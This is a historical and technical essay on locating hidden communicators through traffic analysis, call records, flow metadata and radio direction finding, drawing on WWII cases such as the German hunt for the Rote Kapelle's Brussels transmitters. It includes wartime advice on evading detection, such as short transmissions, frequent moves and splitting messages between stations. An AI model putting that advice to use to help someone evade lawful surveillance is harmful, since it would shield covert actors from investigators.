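# Finding clandestine communicators by direction finding, traffic analysis and metadata

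## What can be learned about a message without reading it?

Traffic analysis draws conclusions from who contacts whom, where, when, how often and at what length, without reading the messages. Cryptanalysis, by contrast, breaks codes and ciphers to read the text. Since the age of Morse, analysts have used traffic analysis alongside direction finding, which locates a radio transmitter by measuring the direction its signal arrives from. Armies, intelligence services, police forces and network engineers use these methods. *Introducing Traffic Analysis* (Danezis and Clayton, 2007) quotes Diffie and Landau's verdict that "traffic analysis, not cryptanalysis, is the backbone of communications intelligence", and reports that British analysts at Bletchley Park used traffic analysis to estimate the size of the German air force.

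Metadata is data about a communication other than its content, which is the words, sounds or pictures the sender wants to convey. The proposed EU regulation discussed in *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) defines it similarly, as the data that a network processes in order to carry content. This includes the source and destination, the location of the device, and the date, time, duration and type of the communication. In its Tele2 and Watson judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that such data can be used to build a profile of a person that is no less sensitive than the content.

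### One message by three routes

Shortly before midnight, eastern time, on 12 March 1942, a radio monitor at Laredo, Texas, took down 174 letters of slow, hand-keyed Morse on a frequency of 11,220 kilocycles. The monitor worked for the Radio Intelligence Division (RID), the wartime listening service of the US Federal Communications Commission. According to Sterling's *The U.S. Hunt for Axis Agent Radios*, the letters were an enciphered report from a German agent in Rio de Janeiro that a steamship had sighted the liner Queen Mary off Recife. What could an outsider learn from the signal without deciphering it, and what if the agent had sent the same letters by mobile phone or over the internet?

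Short wave is the band of radio frequencies from roughly 3 to 30 megahertz, which includes 11,220 kilocycles (11.22 megahertz). Part of a short-wave signal, the ground wave, travels along the ground and fades within a short distance. Another part, the sky wave, rises to the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, and comes back down far away. The sky wave lets a suitcase-sized transmitter in Brazil reach Germany, but it also carries the signal to Texas. The German service taught its agents to build antennas that favoured the home station and gave eavesdroppers as little signal as possible, but listeners in Laredo still heard this message.

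The listener at Laredo had the frequency, the hour, the length, the operator's style of keying and the call sign, EVI, the letters by which the station identified itself. Call signs are part of a schedule, the agreed plan of times and frequencies on which an agent exchanges messages with his control station at home. The agent had enciphered his message's date, time and letter count at the start of the transmission. Hiding the count achieved little, since anyone who copied the letters could count them. Military traffic revealed more. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, an enciphered message typically carried a serial number, its urgency and size, and designators, usually enciphered, for the sender and the addressees.

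An intercept station can collect all this without anyone's permission if it has a good receiver and someone listening at the right moment. But the interception reveals nothing directly about the recipient, because anyone tuned to the frequency can receive the message and a control station that only listens transmits no signal.

Suppose the agent now rings his contact on a mobile phone and reads out the letters. His phone connects by radio to a cell site, a mast with antennas that serve the surrounding area. The SIM card, the chip that identifies a customer to the network, carries a subscriber number (the IMSI), and the handset has its own identifier (the IMEI). The phone company writes a call detail record for billing and other purposes, and the industry's standard for these records is 3GPP's *TS 32.250* (2021). A copy of its list of fields, iTecSpec's *Definition of charging information*,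 requires the caller's IMSI and the number called, plus the IMEI where the network has it. Where a company has switched the function on, every outgoing attempt produces a record, so even an unanswered call can be recorded. A telecoms vendor's glossary, Bandwidth's *Call Detail Records (CDRs)*, says the records also include the date, the duration, whether anyone picked up, and the cell towers involved, from which the company can work out roughly where the parties were.

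Because the card and handset have separate numbers, an agent who changes his SIM card but keeps his phone leaves the same IMEI in both sets of records. He is visible even when he calls no one, since a phone in a cellular network signals more or less continuously to update its location, as Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) note in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*. The outsider here is the phone company, along with anyone who can demand, buy or steal its records. Unlike the monitor at Laredo, the company can look back at a call that interested nobody at the time, for as long as it keeps the data.

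Finally, suppose the agent pastes his letters into an encrypted messaging app. His device divides the data into packets, small blocks that each carry the IP addresses (numerical network addresses) of the sending and receiving machines. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026) point out in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* that encryption cannot remove addresses, packet lengths and timing, because the network needs them to route and control the traffic. An internet provider can summarize a whole connection in a flow record, which lists the two addresses, the ports (numbers that direct data to a particular program on a machine), the start and end times and the volume of data.

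If an app relays messages through a central server, the network provider can see that its customer is communicating with the server, but not where the messages go next. The company that runs the app can see which account wrote to which and when, though how much of this it stores depends on the app's design. *Ember* (2026) describes a service without a central server, in which messages pass directly between users' devices, so no central machine can observe the social graph, the map of who talks to whom. The traffic can still be observed at network level, and a captured device may reveal contact names and the times of last activity.

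### Detecting, linking, locating, naming

"Finding" a hidden communicator can mean four different things. Detecting is noticing that a hidden channel exists. Linking is working out which ends belong together, or that two transmissions came from one sender. Locating is establishing where an end is. Naming is identifying the person there. A claim of success is hard to judge without knowing which of these the searchers managed and what help they had.

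Privacy researchers have precise terms for what an observer fails to learn. In Pfitzmann and Hansen's vocabulary, a message is undetectable if an observer cannot sufficiently tell whether it exists. Two messages are unlinkable if he cannot sufficiently tell whether they are related. If all senders are equally likely, the probability that two unlinkable messages share a sender stays close to one divided by the number of senders. A person is anonymous if the observer cannot sufficiently pick him out of an anonymity set, the group of people who could each be the one sought, given the evidence so far. One of these properties can fail while another holds. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that an observer may use timing to link all the encrypted messages of one transaction and still not learn who is behind it.

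The RID's Portuguese case shows that a station can be detected and located before the monitors know whom it is calling. In September 1941 monitors in Miami heard a station signing UU2 whose procedures matched no authorised service. Bearings, the directions measured from several stations, crossed near Lisbon. UU2 called almost nightly, but the monitors heard no reply for more than a month, until two posts in the United States picked up an answer from a station signing CNA, which further bearings placed in South Africa. A few days later the Lisbon transmitter returned under a new call sign, BX7. The monitors recognised it by the characteristics of its signal, and it led them to a second outstation, in Portuguese West Africa.

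By then the division had detected the network from metadata, linked three stations and placed each of them in a city, a country or a colony, but it could not have named any of the members. The names came from the content of the messages, after American cryptanalysts broke the cipher. In March 1942 the Lisbon station sent an order that included a code name, a hotel, a street and the surname of the man who was to collect letters there. According to Sterling, messages of this kind enabled Allied intelligence officers to break up the group that summer.

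Direction finding can locate a transmitter correctly, but it cannot show whose side the operator is on. In the spring of 1940 the division came across an unidentified transmitter exchanging coded messages with a station that signed AOR. Direction finders put the transmitter on Long Island and AOR near Hamburg. These locations suggested a German spy on Long Island, but the operators were from the FBI. The Germans had recruited a German-American, William Sebold, who told the Bureau. Its men were running his station and feeding Hamburg false or harmless information.

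An exact address does not necessarily lead to an arrest, either. In 1942 an RID officer in Valparaíso, Chile, tracked a moving German transmitter for weeks and found that every second week it transmitted from the house of a licensed radio amateur, Guillermo Zeller. Chilean officers searched the house twice without finding the set. On the second visit they noticed a box in the basement that supposedly held a sewing machine, but did not open it. The RID officer eventually found the box in a grocery, with the transmitter inside. When the police arrested most of the group in October, the man who had operated the main transmitter was gone.

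Which of the four tasks is hard depends on the route and on who is watching.

| Observer | Detecting | Linking | Locating | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio intercept station | Must pick one weak signal out of a crowded band | Must also hear the reply, perhaps on another frequency | Bearings from several stations | No name in the signal |
| Phone company | Records the call, but it looks like any other | Both numbers are in the record | Area around the cell site | Customer details, if genuine |
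| Internet provider | Records the connection, but it looks like any other | Often only as far as the app's server | The customer's line or cell | Account holder, who may not be the user |
| Messaging service | Handles the message, but the account looks like any other | Both accounts | Roughly, from the IP address | Whatever the user supplied |

Radio monitors could pick out a suspicious transmission by its odd procedure, but then needed weeks to work out which stations were communicating with each other. A phone company records both parties to every call, but it is hard to tell which of millions of ordinary-looking pairs matter. In a large population, even a good test for suspicious calls will flag many innocent people.

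### Every contact adds an observation

A hidden communicator could avoid nearly all of this by never communicating, but then he would be useless. Each contact delivers something, such as a report, an order or a request for money, but it also gives an outsider one more observation.

Some invented figures show how observations add up. Suppose each transmission has an independent 2% chance of being noticed. The chance of going unnoticed through n transmissions is then 0.98ⁿ: about 82% after ten, 36% after fifty and 13% after a hundred. Suppose also that, once someone has noticed, the searchers start with a million suspects. If each further contact ties the communicator to a time and place that fit only one in ten of the remaining suspects, six contacts reduce the million to one. Real searches go more slowly because observations overlap. People who were in a district on Monday tend to be there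 on Tuesday too, so a second sighting in the same place excludes far fewer of them. Still, Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that for an observer who forgets nothing, the anonymity set (here, the remaining suspects) normally only shrinks. The main exception is when the observer receives false information.

The number of suspects can overstate how well a person is hidden. A better measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that suspect i is the person sought. Entropy is measured in bits and is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify that person. Liu and colleagues compare ten equally likely suspects with a hundred of whom one carries 90% of the probability. The ten leave about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, while the hundred leave only about 1.1, slightly more than two equally likely suspects would.

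The 2% would not stay at 2% either, at least for an agent with regular habits. A U.S. Department of Defense introduction to traffic analysis lists call signs, frequencies, locations and schedules among its products, and notes that they help intercept stations. A listener who has learned the schedule knows when to tune in, which made convenient routines dangerous in wartime. CIA's *Agent Radio Operation During World War II*, an anonymous insider's account, describes agents who had five to ten frequencies but kept using the same one at the same hour every day, whatever their base told them. Some were lazy, while others had only certain hours free because of the job or household that gave them cover.

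According to the same account, the lone agents who survived transmitted only when they had something important to send, kept their transmissions short and moved often. The account gives no figures and attributes many outcomes to luck, so we cannot tell how much these habits helped. The people at the base clearly believed that minutes mattered, because as many as five operators would listen to one agent at once and piece together the fragments each had caught, so that he could stop sending sooner.

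Both agents and their control stations were impatient for messages to be sent. One agent was so anxious to send his that he kept ignoring the lookout on the roof, so his colleagues tied a string to his wrist that the lookout could use to pull his hand from the key. In February 1942 the German control station in Lisbon was demanding to know why its man in West Africa had sent nothing about an expected Allied landing. Danezis, in the slides *Introducing Traffic Analysis*, states as a general rule that attacks exploit the need to communicate quickly and efficiently, and that defences are costly and slow the user down. If an agent waits for a safe moment to transmit, for example, the news may no longer matter by the time it is sent.

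In March 1942, three of six agent transmitters in Rio de Janeiro reported the arrival of the Queen Mary on the twelfth, and the ship filled the agents' messages until after she sailed on the twentieth. Most of the agents sent no further messages. The Brazilian authorities, with help from an RID officer and his mobile direction-finding equipment, arrested some 200 people, and the network that had signed EVI never transmitted again.

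## How does direction finding locate a hidden transmitter?

The bearings that placed UU2 near Lisbon came from aerials whose output depends on the direction they face. The simplest is a loop, a coil of wire on an upright frame that the operator can turn. The electric field of a wave travelling along the ground is vertical, so it produces a voltage in the loop's two vertical sides. When the loop stands edge-on to the transmitter, the wave reaches one side slightly before the other, and the small difference between the two voltages is the signal. When the loop stands face-on, a position called the null, the wave reaches both sides at once, so the voltages cancel and the operator hears nothing.

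Operators take bearings on the null, where the loop's output falls to zero, because it is much sharper than the loudest position. Turning the loop 5 degrees from the null raises the output to about 9% of its maximum, while turning it 5 degrees from the loudest position lowers the output by less than half a per cent. A loop has two nulls, half a turn apart, so the transmitter could lie in either of two opposite directions. The operator finds out which is right by combining the loop's signal with that of a second, upright aerial.

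A sky wave makes the loop's null unreliable. The wave comes down at an angle, and the ionosphere and the earth's magnetic field have twisted its polarization, the direction in which its electric field points. The horizontal part of the field produces a voltage in the top and bottom of the loop that does not cancel when the loop is face-on to the transmitter, so the null blurs or moves to a false direction. On long and medium waves this happens mainly after dark, because the ionosphere absorbs most sky waves by day, so engineers named it the "night effect". A loop accurate to one or two degrees in daylight could be wrong by 30 or even 90 degrees at night. On short wave, sky waves arrive at any hour.

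In August 1918 a British Army officer, Frank Adcock, described an aerial that usually has much less polarization error than a loop. He connected separate vertical aerials, set some distance apart, so that the receiver still measured the difference between them but any voltage in the horizontal wiring cancelled out. Engineers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, who built a fixed Adcock aerial to study it, considered the loop fundamentally limited by polarization error. However, an Adcock takes up more room than a loop. According to *German WW2 SIGINT/COMINT* (Farson, 2008), large fixed German stations often used Adcocks, while vans carried loops. This made sense because the fixed stations had to work with sky waves from far away, while the vans were looking for the ground wave.

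### Crossing the bearings

A bearing error of ε degrees shifts the line sideways by d × tan ε at a distance d. An error of 2 degrees shifts it by about 14 km at 400 km, while an error of 5 degrees shifts it by only 87 m at 1 km. A searcher can therefore gain more by moving closer than by using a better aerial.

One bearing shows only that the transmitter lies somewhere along a line. A second bearing, taken from another place, gives a fix where the two lines cross, and its accuracy depends on the angle θ between them. If each line has a typical sideways error s, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the fix is s√2 / sin θ. With s at 14 km, the fix is typically off by about 20 km when the lines cross at right angles, 40 km at 30 degrees and 76 km at 15 degrees.

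According to *German D/F and Intercepting System Against Illicit Transmitters* (1945), bearings from German stations on the Continent crossed at too acute an angle in Norway. The Germans therefore often had to rely mainly on stations inside Norway, most of which belonged to the air force. Novotny, Hockauf and Grachegg, who had worked in the German intercept organisation, wrote the account in Oslo under British control.

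Three bearings almost never meet at a single point. They enclose a small triangle, known as a cocked hat, and the transmitter is often outside it. If each line is equally likely to pass to the left or the right of the transmitter, there are eight equally likely combinations, and only two of them put the transmitter inside the triangle. The triangle can be small even when all three bearings are bad, because they can nearly meet at a point by luck. According to the 1947 paper *Statistical theory of d.f. fixing*, the reliability of a fix does not, with some qualifications, depend on the size of its cocked hat.

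Statistical plotting instead starts from each station's usual bearing error, which the station can learn by practising on transmitters in known places. The plotter then looks for the most probable position, which is the point that minimises Σ (hᵢ / dᵢσᵢ)². In this sum, hᵢ is the distance from the point to bearing line i, dᵢ is the distance from the point to the station that took the bearing, and σᵢ is that station's usual error in radians. If two stations both have a usual error of 2 degrees, the sideways error is 7 km for a station 200 km away and 28 km for one 800 km away, so the nearer station's bearing counts sixteen times as much.

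The plotter can also draw an ellipse that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the transmitter. The ellipse is long and thin where the bearings are nearly parallel. Additional bearings shrink it, because averaging four equally good bearings from the same direction halves the random error of one. Averaging does not remove an error that all the bearings share, as when a tilt in the ionosphere bends every path the same way.

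Britain's Radio Security Service (R.S.S.), which searched for enemy agents' transmissions, eventually adopted statistical plotting. The Germans probably never did, according to *The Funkabwehr* (1946), R.S.S.'s study of its German counterpart.

### The German search, stage by stage

The Funkabwehr, Germany's radio security service, consisted of two organisations that distrusted each other but used much the same methods. One was under the armed forces high command and the other under the Order Police (Orpo). R.S.S. pieced together their methods from interrogations and captured papers. *German Radio Intelligence* (Praun, 1950) gives the perspective of a former chief of army and armed forces signals, who relied on fellow officers' recollections because he had no comprehensive records.

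A search began with operators who listened for signals they could not account for. The Funkabwehr aimed to keep a quarter of its receiving positions, or "banks", on this general search and the rest on known transmitters. Each searcher was meant to cover a band 100 kilocycles wide, but covering the whole short-wave band this way would have taken 270 operators at a time. The Germans had too few receivers for that, so many searchers covered wider bands. The number of known agents' links also grew faster than the number of receivers. At the end of 1944 only two of the twenty banks at Jüterbog, south of Berlin, were on general search, although the other operators did some searching between the scheduled transmissions they were following.

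Most of what a searcher hears is harmless, and he has to recognise it quickly and move on. The German operators had lists of known call signs and schedules, and they knew the habits of army, commercial and other stations. They also knew what agents' traffic usually sounded like, but they could miss agents who sounded different. Milorg, the Norwegian military resistance, had a transmitter in Oslo that sent messages to the Norwegian embassy in Stockholm for most of a year. The Oslo intercept station was within range of its ground wave, but the operator used an unfamiliar calling procedure, and no one reported the signal as illicit. Novotny and his colleagues write that Norwegian police caught the operator by chance in February 1945, and that Soviet home stations using commercial procedure passed for commercial stations for years.

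Searchers generally heard the control station first and then had to look for the agent answering it. R.S.S. quotes an estimate of about two weeks, "a very rough average", between first hearing a new control station and first hearing its agent. Novotny and colleagues give one to two weeks for agents of a network the Germans already knew. Each operator wore split headphones connected to two receivers, one for the control station and one for the agent. But if the control station transmitted exactly 500 kilocycles above or below the agent's frequency, the German receivers produced a whistle that drowned out the agent.

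A station near the agent could not always hear the transmitter, because there is a skip zone between the area the ground wave reaches and the area where the long-range sky wave comes down. *Wideband HF Skywave Propagation* (2026) describes this zone as a gap that radio users can fill only by sending signals up at a steep angle. The Oslo station, for example, could not hear a transmitter around Elverum, little more than 100 km away. Stations much further away could hear such a transmitter, so the first bearings usually had to come from them.

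Once an operator had found a suspicious signal, the long-range direction finders had to find it too before it stopped. The police had the better arrangement, because their intercept operator could send the sound of the signal by telephone line to loudspeakers in the direction-finding stations, and all of them could take a bearing on it at once. Most of the armed forces' stations had no such connection, so they received a description of the signal in advance and had to search for it themselves. R.S.S. judged the system as a whole "somewhat cumbersome". Praun writes that several direction-finding teams received a coded alert within ten seconds of the first interception. That may have been true of the best-connected stations after the reorganisation of 1943, but it does not match what R.S.S. learned about the rest.

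The stations reported their bearings to Berlin, where plotters drew them on a map. Novotny and his colleagues put the accuracy at 30 to 50 km, generally good enough for a car sent to the area to come within range of the ground wave. Farson gives 2 to 3 km for the fixed stations, but at 400 km this would require bearings accurate to less than half a degree. Novotny and his colleagues, who used the system, are more believable, but even their figure may overstate the accuracy. R.S.S. found a number of cases in which the cars never picked up the ground wave, and thought poor long-range bearings and plotting were probably to blame.

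Two or three cars would start from different places, take bearings on the signal and find where the lines crossed. Often only one car was available, so its crew took bearings from two points in turn, drove to where the lines crossed and began again. Some crews also carried a portable set so that they could take the second bearing without moving the car. These methods worked only while the agent was transmitting, and a car travelling at 40 km/h covers little more than 3 km during a five-minute message.

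The crews usually wore civilian clothes and drove ordinary-looking cars with hidden aerials, although people in Greece apparently soon learned to recognise the Funkabwehr's Opels. On the Norwegian coast, they also used boats.

Direction-finding cars could narrow the area down to a kilometre or two, and the search then had to continue on foot. Before 1943, a search in a built-up area seldom narrowed the location further than a particular block of houses. Early that year the police signals school near Berlin brought out the Guertel ("belt") receiver, designed by Lieutenant Fuchs. It measured 30 by 15 by 3 centimetres, so a man could wear it on a belt under his clothes. The strap around his neck was the loop antenna. Since the loop lay flat against his chest, the signal was weakest when he faced the transmitter. Farson's *Das Gürtelpeilgerät* gives the set's range as 1 to 3 km and describes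 a signal meter disguised as a wristwatch. It also says that the set was developed for the Order Police, who received it first. By the end of 1943 it was in general use in the armed forces' units too.

The belt receiver did not need to be very accurate. At 50 metres, a 5-degree error shifts the line by only about 4 metres, and at that range the ground wave is strong enough for a loop to work well. To find the right floor of a tall building, the searchers could switch off the fuses one floor at a time and listen for the signal to stop. Farson describes a quieter method of watching the disc in each electricity meter for pulses in time with the Morse. British agents got round this by using batteries or turning on the stove.

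Direction finding from aircraft also depended on the ground wave. In 1942 the Funkabwehr acquired a squadron of Fieseler Storch light aircraft with loops fixed to the wing tips. When the crew picked up a ground wave, they flew towards it taking photographs, then turned off and approached again on a different course. The transmitter should then appear in the photographs taken where the two courses crossed. This probably worked best over flat, partisan-held country on the eastern front, where cars could not go. In Norway the one available Storch never produced a cross bearing that the cars could use. Novotny and his colleagues advise an operator who spots such an aircraft to drift slowly off frequency, so that the crew think they are flying out of range, because stopping would confirm that he was near. Faster aircraft did better against a large fixed target. Praun reports that in 1943 they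 located the British control station about forty miles north-west of London, and that photographs of its aerials confirmed the find.

The Germans also tried to locate transmitters using very high frequencies, above 30 megacycles, which some agents used to talk to aircraft overhead. These signals did not return to earth as sky waves, so distant stations could not take bearings to give the cars a starting area. A German company with ten mobile detachments intercepted a fair amount of this traffic in western Europe, but according to R.S.S. it had very little success locating the transmitters. Praun reports that the Germans arrested all twelve American agents using such sets in northern France around the time of the invasion, but he does not say whether direction finding led to the arrests.

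### Fifteen minutes or several months

Reports that reached Britain during the war described a far more impressive system. A central station in Paris supposedly had 300 banks, with 150 each at Brest, Augsburg and Nuremberg, and operators there watched the radio bands on oscilloscope screens and noticed any new signal within two minutes. Seven minutes later, bearings accurate to less than half a degree had narrowed its position to a radius of about 1.5 to 10 kilometres, and the cars were in action five minutes after that. In a town where cars were stationed, the Germans could supposedly find a transmitter in less than 15 minutes. Some reports gave a figure of an hour and a half.

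After the war R.S.S. found no real evidence for an organisation of this kind. German intercept stations averaged four to ten banks, and the largest it had a definite record of, at Jüterbog, had twenty. Most operations failed completely or in part, and the successful ones often took weeks or even months to locate the transmitter with any precision. Praun had every reason to flatter the service, but he too writes of "months of diligent observation" before an arrest.

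R.S.S. concluded that the German authorities had deliberately spread exaggerated reports to discourage the Allies from using secret radios. It reasoned that the reports probably had a common origin, because they came from apparently separate sources, agreed with one another and were wrong. This is an inference, since R.S.S. cites no German order or confession, and frightened agents could also have passed the same rumour around. If the Germans did start it, the rumour was an easy way to reduce secret transmissions, because an operator who believes he has only fifteen minutes before he is located sends less.

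According to an account of wartime agents' radio work on campx.ca, French operators soon learned that a long transmission in a large town would probably bring a detection van within about half an hour. This is compatible with the R.S.S. findings if the Germans already knew the station. They could reach the district quickly when they had followed a transmitter for weeks, knew its schedule and had cars waiting in the town. Finding a new transmitter took longer, and even with a van in the district, they still had to search the last few hundred metres on foot.

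The Funkabwehr's men were eager to explain their failures to their interrogators. They complained of too little equipment and training, but R.S.S. pointed out that the service had plenty of reasonably well-equipped mobile units by the second half of the war. R.S.S. accepted most of their technical difficulties as genuine. Their sets were inaccurate above 12,000 kilocycles, at night, and near large stretches of water or electrical installations such as transformers. The men also reported trouble at full moon, which R.S.S. did not explain. The Germans taught their own agents about some of these weaknesses and believed that Allied agents were exploiting them.

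Short transmissions and frequent moves were among the most important difficulties agents created for the searchers. A short message left less time to alert the direction finders and gave the cars fewer bearings. A move could make earlier bearings useless. Novotny and his colleagues advised operators working in the open to move each time, if possible by more than 40 km. A German long-range fix could be off by about that much, so the move could take the operator out of the area the cars were searching. They thought an operator in Oslo should never spend more than a fortnight at one address or go back to an old one. They also recommended sending half of a message from one station and the rest from another in a different region.

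### Direction finding with modern receivers

On short wave, the ionosphere is still the main difficulty. A single modern station can estimate a transmitter's position by measuring the direction and steepness of the arriving wave, then tracing its path back to the ground with a model of the ionosphere. On a flat earth, a wave arriving at 45 degrees would have come from about 600 km away if it bounced once off a layer 300 km up, 220 km if it bounced once off a layer at 110 km, and 1,200 km if it bounced twice off the higher layer. *HF Single-Station Localization via Multimode Ray Tracing and Time-Frequency Information Fusion* (2026) identifies this ambiguity as a central problem, since ordinary direction-finding data do not show which path the wave took.

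Several receivers that hear the same signal can locate its transmitter by comparing arrival times instead of directions. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if one receiver picks up a signal a microsecond before another, the transmitter is 300 metres closer to the first. All the points that fit this difference lie on a hyperbola. A third receiver gives a second curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross, though sometimes a fourth receiver is needed to choose between two crossing points. The receivers need no turning loops or large aerials, but their clocks must agree very closely, because an error of ten billionths of a second changes the measured difference in distance by 3 metres. One short burst can be enough if all the receivers catch it, so searchers don't have to wait for the next transmission while they drive closer.

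*Ultra-precise TDoA-based Localization of Frequency Hopping LPWAN Transmitters* (2026) describes a test of this method in the centre of Ilmenau, Germany. The test used low-power, long-range transmitters, of the kind found in sensor networks, that hopped between frequencies. The researchers took at least 50 measurements at each position. Errors grew when something blocked the direct path to a receiver, which the researchers consider the realistic case in a dense city, but they still judged the results good enough to be useful. However, no one was trying to hide the transmitters, so the researchers did not have to notice an unfamiliar signal among all the others, as the German search operators did.

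## How were the Rote Kapelle's transmitters found?

The Funkabwehr's best-known case began with a transmitter in Brussels that was sending intelligence to Moscow. The Germans named the case the Rote Kapelle, usually translated as "Red Orchestra". According to the CIA's *The Rote Kapelle* (1979), the Abwehr, German military intelligence, already used *Kapelle* (a band or a chapel) for secret transmitters and the operations against them. The name at first covered only the Brussels operation, but the Germans extended it as the investigation spread to the Netherlands, Germany, France, Switzerland and Italy.

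Historians no longer see all these people as a single ring under central direction, though the shared name made them look like one. The CIA history describes a conductor in Moscow and a maestro in the field, but many of its own details don't fit that description. In Brussels alone, the Soviet officer Konstantin Jeffremov ran a network separate from that of Leopold Trepper, the senior Soviet officer in western Europe, and Moscow had not told Trepper that Jeffremov was coming. In Berlin, the air force officer Harro Schulze-Boysen and Arvid Harnack, an official in the economics ministry, belonged to a German resistance movement that wanted to bring down Hitler and also passed information to Moscow. The groups did depend on one another for radio links, though, which helped the Germans get from one group to the next.

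Much of the detail about the radio search comes from one man, Wilhelm Flicke. A translator's note to his *Ideas for the Establishment of an Atlantic Intercept Service* (1951) says that he spent some 30 years in the German intercept service, became the official historian of the armed forces' cipher department, and wrote a "fictionalized" book about the Rote Kapelle. *The War in the Ether* (1952), a series in the US Army Security Agency journal *ASA Review*, names no author and gives its source only as "original German materials". But the same translator, Ray Pettengill, also translated Flicke's *War Secrets in the Ether* (1953). That book's chapter on the case matches the article almost sentence for sentence, so the two count as one source.

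Flicke writes that Moscow had about 25 agent stations in Europe in May 1941. In June, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the network grew to 78 circuits, or radio links. Flicke's book gives the figure as 78 "stations", which may not be equivalent, since one station can work several links. Much of the growth came from stations that the Soviets had set up before the war and kept silent until it began. In August, German operators copied at least 600 messages. If all 78 circuits were still active then, 600 messages would average fewer than eight per circuit for the month, which gave the direction finders very few transmissions for locating most of the stations.

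### From a signal to a house

The Brussels station was much busier. Before the invasion, Soviet agents in Belgium and France could send reports through Soviet embassies and trade missions. After these closed, the Brussels transmitter was probably the only link with Moscow for Trepper and his partner in France, Henri Robinson. It also carried Schulze-Boysen's material from Berlin. According to the CIA history, the operator, Mikhail Makarov, had more traffic than he could handle, so Moscow sent him an assistant, Anton Danilov, in the summer, and a cipher clerk, Sofie Posnanska, joined them in October.

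The Germans later found about 500 enciphered messages that the station had sent. It sent about three a day if these all dated from after the invasion, or nearly one a day if they went back to May 1940, when Makarov began transmitting from Brussels. Either way, the direction finders had far more chances to locate it than they had with an average circuit.

German operators first heard the station on 26 June 1941, according to Flicke, or on 28 June, according to the CIA's history. They could not read the messages, and Flicke says direction finders did not confirm until November that the transmitter was in Brussels. Similarly, according to the CIA's history, an Abwehr officer, Henry Piepe, took charge of the hunt for a station somewhere in Belgium around October or November. But according to the introduction to that history, the Abwehr began its operation in August, against a station the Funkabwehr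 had already detected in Brussels. Perhaps the Germans had a rough position by August and a dependable one only in November.

Piepe's direction finders narrowed the search to Etterbeek, a district of Brussels. On 12 December they identified the house, 101 rue des Atrébates, and early the next morning the Germans raided it and caught Danilov transmitting. The belt receiver did not exist yet, and neither account explains how the searchers found the house within the district. They may have used the method Flicke describes in Antwerp the previous April, when a man dressed as a locksmith carried a direction finder in a suitcase and narrowed the search to a few houses.

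The search had taken 170 days, even though the station transmitted heavily from a fixed address. The Germans needed more than four months to be sure which city it was in, then six weeks at most to find the house.

Flicke counts six arrests, while the CIA history names four people: Danilov, Posnanska, Rita Arnould (who helped run the house) and Makarov (who walked in the next day). Trepper walked in too, but the Germans let him go because he had convincing papers as a businessman from France, and he warned the others. One of them was Anatoly Gurevich, the head of the Brussels network, who fled to France around 15 December. His code name was Kent, and the CIA history calls him Victor Sukolov.

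Direction finding led the Germans to the radio crew but not to the men in charge. The Germans briefly held the most important Soviet agent in western Europe without knowing it.

### The second Brussels station

The surviving agents lay low for several months. In May 1942 Trepper handed what was left of Kent's network to Jeffremov, whose radio operator was Johann Wenzel, a German communist. Wenzel had been in contact with Moscow since at least December 1940, but only occasionally. He now agreed to transmit full-time. In June the Germans seized a transmitter that Trepper used in Paris, and he then began sending his own intelligence through Wenzel as well.

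The Germans took bearings on the new Brussels station that same month, raided it on the night of 29–30 June and arrested Wenzel after a short gunfight. He had apparently kept up his link for about eighteen months while transmitting little, but was caught about six weeks after he began full-time work. Heavier transmitting may not be the only reason, because by 1942 the Germans also had informers in the network. One of them, Charles Mathieu, had already told them that the group was working again. According to an Abwehr report of March 1943, reproduced in the CIA history, the informers could otherwise establish only that some members were German or spoke German, so the Germans needed direction finding to locate the transmitter.

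Horst Kopkow, whose Gestapo section had taken over the investigation, likewise credited the Order Police. He said after the war, in *Supplement to notes on the Espionage Organization "Rote Kapelle"*, that only their radio plotting had made it possible to penetrate the group in Belgium. But his account starts with the raid on Wenzel and omits the one in December 1941, so it is not a good guide to the order of events.

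The CIA's narrative dates Wenzel's arrest to 30 July, a month later than the Abwehr report. The Abwehr's June date must be right, because after the arrest Trepper told Jeffremov to get a new identity, and the Germans caught Jeffremov collecting his new papers on 22 July.

Those papers came from the Abwehr. Jeffremov had asked the network's forger for them, the forger had turned to Mathieu, and Mathieu had passed the order to the Germans. They let Jeffremov take the papers and arrested him in a side street 500 metres away. He told them about his next meetings, and at one of these they arrested a courier, Maurice Peper. Peper led them to a restaurant in Amsterdam where he was due to meet Anton Winterink, the head of the Dutch group. The Germans did not discover that Winterink was also the group's radio operator until they searched his flat, where they found his transmitter. Unlike in Brussels,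 where they had started with a signal and then had to find the people, they reached this transmitter through a person and needed no bearings.

### From captured papers to Berlin

In the house in the rue des Atrébates, the Germans found a radio, enciphered messages, letters and notes in secret ink that hinted at branches in France and the Netherlands, and a scrap of paper on which someone had enciphered a message. They nearly wasted this evidence, because the Abwehr office in Brussels refused to go on working with the radio men and soon gave up the house. By the time photographs of the papers reached the radio men about six weeks later, the books in the house had disappeared, including the one that was the key to the cipher. The housekeeper remembered eight or nine titles. Cryptanalysts bought copies and identified the right book from a character's name, "Proctor", which they had recovered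 from the scrap of paper.

The messages contained names and addresses because Moscow's radio links with Berlin had broken down. APuZ (1955), a German journal of politics and contemporary history, also mentions frequent failures in July 1941, with disastrous effects. According to Flicke, the stations were supposed to change call signs with each transmission, but they got out of step and could not find each other again. Moscow therefore radioed Kent the details of three contacts in Berlin and told him to restore the connection. On 28 August 1941, a German station in Prague intercepted a message giving Kent the Charlottenburg address of one agent, Ilse Stöbe. The Germans could not read it at the time, but they kept it and deciphered it the following year.

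Kent travelled to Berlin in the autumn of 1941 but could not repair the sets there, so Schulze-Boysen kept sending most of his material through Brussels. A call-sign procedure meant to make the Berlin stations harder to follow had thus increased traffic at the Brussels station, which the Germans were hunting, and had led to agents' addresses being sent by radio.

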